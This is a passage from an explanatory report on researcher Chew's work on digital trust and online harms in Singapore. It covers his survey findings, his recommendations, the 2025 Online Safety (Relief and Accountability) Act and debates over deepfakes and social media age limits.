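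One objection is that distrust is sometimes warranted. When the older OCBC customers gave up internet banking, as Chew and Soon noted, the authorities were still working out who should bear the losses from scams. A customer who doubted her ability to spot a fake message may have been right to stop. According to Chew's 2026 article, AI tutors may give less accurate feedback to students who differ from the people in the training data. Such students have good reason to be wary.

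Chew partly accepts this. He writes that digitally literate people are better able to "calibrate trust appropriately", and he warns against both misplaced confidence and blanket distrust. He also wants institutions to respond visibly when their systems fail, which would give people better grounds for trust. But his survey results show how much people trust institutions, not whether the institutions deserve it. To test calibration, he would have to compare people's trust in particular services with those services' records of breaches, errors and refunds. If digitally literate people were better at placing more trust in services with better records, he would have a much stronger case for teaching literacy.

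### Responses and later policy

No official or scholar seems to have responded publicly to the two 2026 working papers or the trust divide article. Chew does not appear to have published more on these subjects since April 2026. He also does not appear to have taken a public position on the risks of advanced AI systems.

Government policy has moved in a similar direction, though there is no sign his work prompted it. In September 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said Singapore was building safeguards alongside adoption so that people could use AI with confidence, according to CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026). In May, Education Minister Desmond Lee announced that students in universities, polytechnics and technical institutes would be able to learn AI skills within their own disciplines from the 2027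 academic year, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore to embed baseline AI skills across all higher education courses* (2026). The plan fits the framework's emphasis on career-related skills but won't do much for adults who have already left education, such as the home baker.

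## How does he think online harms should be tackled?

Chew wants platforms to remove harmful content faster, and he wants tougher laws against the people who post it and more help for victims. He also wants schools, families and workplaces to stop treating online abuse as normal. His research offers decent evidence of which harms Singaporeans consider serious and why some victims stay silent, but little evidence of which remedies work. Singapore has since passed a law that provides part of what he asked for, though there is no sign his work caused it.

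### What people consider harmful

*Online Harms in Singapore* (IPS Working Paper No. 68), by Chew, Soon and Kaur (2025), reports a three-stage study funded by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). Chew and his colleagues first compared 21 laws and codes from several countries with the rules of 21 online platforms. They then held ten focus groups with 79 people, while the charity SG Her Empowerment interviewed 12 victims and eight people who help victims, such as lawyers and counsellors. Finally, in March 2025, they surveyed 600 citizens and permanent residents online.

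The survey covered 16 harms. Each respondent saw 12 sets of four and picked the most and least severe harm in each set. A harm's score is the number of times people picked it as most severe minus the number of times they picked it as least severe. These are some of the results:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Intimate images recorded without consent | 578 |
| Promotion of self-harm, suicide or eating disorders | 335 |
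| Targeted harassment | 292 |
| Doxxing (posting someone's address or other details to harass them) | 180 |
| Cyberbullying | −40 |
| Misuse of inauthentic material, such as malicious deepfakes | −291 |
| Starting a "cancel campaign" | −475 |

This method works better than asking people to rate each harm separately, because it forces them to set priorities instead of rating every harm as terrible. But the scores are only relative, so a negative score doesn't mean that people think a harm is trivial. The survey also left out some of the worst harms. Focus groups had already put child sexual abuse, terrorism and organised crime at the top, so the researchers dropped all three. They had left out scams even earlier, because people already knew scams were serious.

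The low score for deepfakes is awkward for Chew and his co-authors, who want a new law against deepfake pornography. They point out that some respondents named deepfakes as a severe harm when answering in their own words. The survey item was also very broad. Someone worried about fake nudes may have chosen "intimate images" and thought of doctored political videos when reading "inauthentic material". A separate question about sexual deepfakes would have settled this.

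The survey probably missed many of the older and less digitally skilled people who find it hardest to get help, because respondents came from a commercial online panel and had to answer in English.

### Who is harmed, and who seeks help

About 60% of respondents had experienced online harms in the previous year, nearly half of them less often than several times a month. Men reported harms slightly more often than women, and people aged 55 and over reported them least often. This doesn't show that men suffer more, because the question measured how often people encountered harm, not how badly it affected them. Scrolling past a slur could count as much as finding one's own intimate videos online. Ten of the 12 victims interviewed were women, but all 12 came from one support centre, so the interviews aren't a reliable guide to who suffers more either.

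Chew and colleagues took their figures on help-seeking from an earlier survey by the Sunlight Alliance for Action, a working group that the government convened in 2021 and that led to the founding of SG Her Empowerment. In that survey, 57% of respondents did not know where to get help, and 43% of those who had experienced harm did nothing because they thought acting would make no difference. An MDDI survey found that 79% of people who had experienced harmful behaviour blocked the user responsible, but only about 46% reported the content or the user to the platform.

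The interviews help explain why. One woman did not want to trouble other people and worried that they wouldn't believe her. Another was afraid that a police report would put her name in the press. A lawyer complained that some judges would issue an urgent order over naked photos while others wouldn't unless someone's life was in danger. Koh, Chia and Chew also blame fear, uncertainty and the design of reporting systems in a separate article, *Online Harms, Part I*. If they are right, telling victims where to report is only part of the answer, because some already know but are too frightened to do it.

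Chew also worries that people are normalising online harms and withdrawing from the internet to cope, as he said in SG Her Empowerment's *SHE study reveals majority of online users have experienced online harms*. When IPS released the 2025 findings that October, The Star's *Non-consensual sexual content, promotion of risky actions among severe online harms* (2025) reported that respondents under 35 had normalised cyberbullying and catfishing (luring someone with a false identity).

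The survey offers little support for this. Respondents under 35 ranked cyberbullying seventh out of 16, while the two older groups ranked it ninth, so the young took it slightly more seriously. The focus groups provide better evidence. Two women in their early twenties described catfishing men as teenagers for fun, though their accounts can't show how common the attitude is.

### What he recommends

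Respondents liked almost every remedy. About 79% thought laws holding perpetrators accountable would be very or extremely helpful, and 77% thought the same of faster removal by social media services. Even the least popular of the 16 options, public campaigns in creative formats, had the support of 63%. Chew and his co-authors made people choose between harms but let them approve of every remedy, so the survey is much less useful for deciding which remedies to spend money on. It also measures people's expectations of what would help, which may be wrong.

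The main recommendations are:

- **Deepfake pornography:** Make it a specific crime, without requiring proof that the offender intended harm or knew of it, because AI tools let people produce such images on a large scale.
- **Platforms:** Set minimum standards for how quickly and openly they respond to reports, and encourage designs that make users pause before posting.
- **Victims:** Publish guides in several languages that explain how to complain, how long it will take and who can help.
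- **Education:** Tailor lessons to age and gender, and teach parents and teachers what to do after something has happened.
- **Offenders:** Offer some of them, especially the young, programmes that teach empathy and help them make amends.

The first and last of these are in tension. A law that ignores intent would apply to a 15-year-old who makes a fake nude of a classmate as a joke, yet he may also be among the offenders who would learn most from facing what he did. The two can work together if the law treats what he did as wrong and a court then sends him to a programme instead of prison. But Chew and his colleagues don't explain how prosecutors or judges should decide who qualifies, beyond saying that victims' needs must come first.

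They also recommend that platforms regularly report how they handle complaints, while acknowledging that respondents thought these reports less helpful than most other measures. The reports would still be useful, because regulators would struggle to enforce any minimum standard without the data.

### Sorting the laws

Victims in Singapore also face a confusing number of laws. Chew, Soon and Chia (2025), in *Borrowing Berlo* (IPS Working Paper No. 63), call them an "alphabet soup" and try to sort them using David Berlo's 1960 model of communication. Berlo divided communication into a source, a message, a channel and a receiver. For online harms, these become the person doing harm, the harmful content, the platform that carries it and the person it hurts. Chew and his co-authors add a fifth part, feedback, which covers how regulators check that platforms comply.

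Here is how three laws fit:

| Law | Parts it regulates | How |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from Harassment Act 2014 | Sender, receiver | Makes harassment, stalking and doxxing crimes; lets victims seek protection orders and damages |
| Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 | Sender, channel | Lets authorities order a person to stop communicating certain content, and order internet providers and app stores to restrict access |
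| Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) | Message, sender, channel, feedback | Defines falsehoods; lets authorities order the author or platform to publish a correction; requires some platforms to report on how they counter the abuse of accounts |

The scheme makes it easier to see what a law is for. For example, a woman whose former colleague keeps sending her threats can see that the harassment law deals with both him and her, whereas POFMA mainly covers false statements that harm the public interest.

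It works less well when Chew and colleagues apply it too broadly. They describe the minister who can order a correction under POFMA as the "receiver", although elsewhere the receiver is the person or public that needs protection. One of their examples for the Online Safety (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2022 is the suspension of a news website's licence for failing to declare its funding. The suspension took place in 2021, before the Act existed, and was a licensing matter that had little to do with harmful content.

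They intend the scheme for officials who plan public information and warn against showing it to the public unchanged. They did not test whether it helps anyone understand the law. A fairly easy test would be to give one group of people a guide based on the scheme and another an ordinary list of laws, then ask both what they would do about a particular case of abuse.

### The new law

In a 2025 lecture on online harms at the Quello Center, Chew discussed the then-forthcoming Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill. Working Paper No. 63 listed the bill's three main proposals: a new agency to act on victims' complaints, new grounds for suing perpetrators, and more disclosure of users' identities.

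The government introduced the bill on 15 October 2025, and Parliament passed it on 5 November. Most of the Act came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development and Information issued Online Safety (Relief and Accountability)* (2026). The new agency, the Online Safety Commission, opened the same day.

So far the Act's remedies cover five of its 13 categories of harm: online harassment, doxxing, online stalking, intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. The government will phase in the other eight. The Ministry of Law sets out the procedure in *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026).

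Suppose a man uses an anonymous account to post intimate photos of his former girlfriend in an online group. She can report him to the Commission immediately and for free. (For harassment or stalking, she would first have to report to the platform and give it 24 hours.) If the Commissioner has reason to suspect harm, he can order the man, the group's administrator or the platform to act, for example by blocking access to the photos, and it is a crime to ignore such an order.

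If she wants to sue but can't prove who posted the photos, she can apply to the Commission for help identifying him. If she wins, the court must award her at least S$5,000 for each image, or S$20,000 in all, so she doesn't have to prove a financial loss. She can also sue the platform if it fails to take reasonable steps after she sends it a formal notice.

This addresses several complaints from Chew's interviews. An authority can now order the removal of a photo without the victim first having to persuade a judge, and any government agency she approaches is supposed to guide her to the right place. But Chew also wanted a law making deepfake pornography a specific crime, and the remedies the Ministry of Law describes don't include one.

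The main worry about the Act is that the Commissioner has too much power. Some MPs warned of overreach and intrusion on users' privacy, according to Asia News Network's *Singapore Parliament passes online harms Bill after more than eight hours* (2025). "Reason to suspect" is a low threshold. That seems right for intimate photos, because a few days' delay can do lasting damage and a mistaken removal does very little harm. It is harder to defend for angry posts about someone's conduct, which may be harassment or fair criticism. People affected by a decision can ask the Commissioner to reconsider and then appeal to a separate panel for S$200, but a post about a current controversy may no longer matter by the time they win.

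The Commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months, most commonly about doxxing and harassment (Sardar, 2026, *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*). More than 90% of the reports it referred to platforms had been resolved. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes reports it didn't refer, and victims may not be satisfied with how their reports were resolved.

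AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) described a content creator who had spent two years dealing with AI-generated videos of a stranger kissing and groping her. The harasser lived overseas. Singapore can order a platform to block such videos, but like any country, it will have much more trouble making someone overseas stop posting them.

### Deepfakes, harmful trends and children

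In newspaper commentaries in 2025, Chew argued that app stores should remove apps that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. This makes sense as a way to reduce casual abuse, since it is easier to remove one app than thousands of images. It wouldn't stop determined people, who can find the same tools on websites.

He also called for an international response to AI-made child abuse material. In Working Paper No. 68, Chew and his colleagues argue that offenders can operate from countries with weak enforcement, and that cooperation should begin with crimes that countries define in similar ways, such as child abuse material and scams. As an example of what cooperation can achieve, they cite the arrest of more than 400 people in early 2025 by police from six Asian jurisdictions.

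In another commentary, he argued that banning one harmful trend leaves its cause in place. A platform can block a hashtag that promotes extreme thinness, but users can invent another, and the system that recommended the posts stays the same. He has also argued that the problems with social media go beyond who can use it. That fits his support for safer design, including special settings for young users, which would protect people already on a platform.

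These arguments are relevant to whether countries should set a minimum age for social media, but they don't settle the question. In a CNA commentary that June, Chew (2025) predicted that new regulation would make using social media "overwhelmingly more conditional", and asked whether use would depend on people's identities or their risk profiles. He warned that a mistake could decide "who gets to belong" online. Someone could share that concern and still support an age limit with good privacy protections. The title of his August commentary, *How Singapore can protect children while helping them navigate social media*, combines protection with guidance, which is also compatible with either supporting or opposing an age limit.

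Australia has gone furthest, with a law that requires major platforms to keep out children under 16. The minister put harm to young people from social media at the top of the country's concerns in the speech introducing the law, *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*. The best argument for such a law is that parents can't easily solve the problem alone. A girl whose parents keep her off social media may lose touch with her friends, but if none of her friends are on it either, she loses much less. A legal limit also puts the burden on companies, which know far more about their products than parents do.

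The early evidence is mostly about enforcement. In January 2026, about a month after the law took effect, Australian officials said platforms had shut off some 4.7 million under-16s' accounts. The figure doesn't show how many children opened new accounts, or whether those who left were happier or safer. By 30 June, Parliament was debating a bill to strengthen enforcement, which Wallace (2026) called very important in *Online Safety Amendment (Strengthening Enforcement for the Social Media Minimum Age) Bill*. The need for a second bill so soon suggests that the first left gaps, but it doesn't show that age limits can't work.

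### Has his work changed policy?

No available source shows that Chew's work changed a law or a government programme. The closest example is from the November 2025 debate, when the opposition MP He Ting Ru cited the IPS study in her *Speech on Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill*. She proposed that the bill also cover material that encourages suicide or self-harm. The study supported her proposal, as respondents had ranked the promotion of such behaviour second out of 16.

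The survey is also unlikely to have influenced the bill much, given the timing. The prime minister had announced the planned law in 2024, before the survey, and IPS released the findings a week after the bill reached Parliament. MDDI paid for the study and may have seen results earlier, but there is no evidence that it changed the bill because of them. Chew and his co-authors presented the survey as support for remedies that the government had already proposed.

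Two of the study's collaborators now have roles in the new system. Natalie Pang is vice-chair of the appeal panel, and SG Her Empowerment, where Chew sits on the board, is one of the Commission's five community partners. Chew therefore works closely with people who help victims and review decisions, but these roles are not evidence that he shaped the rules they follow.
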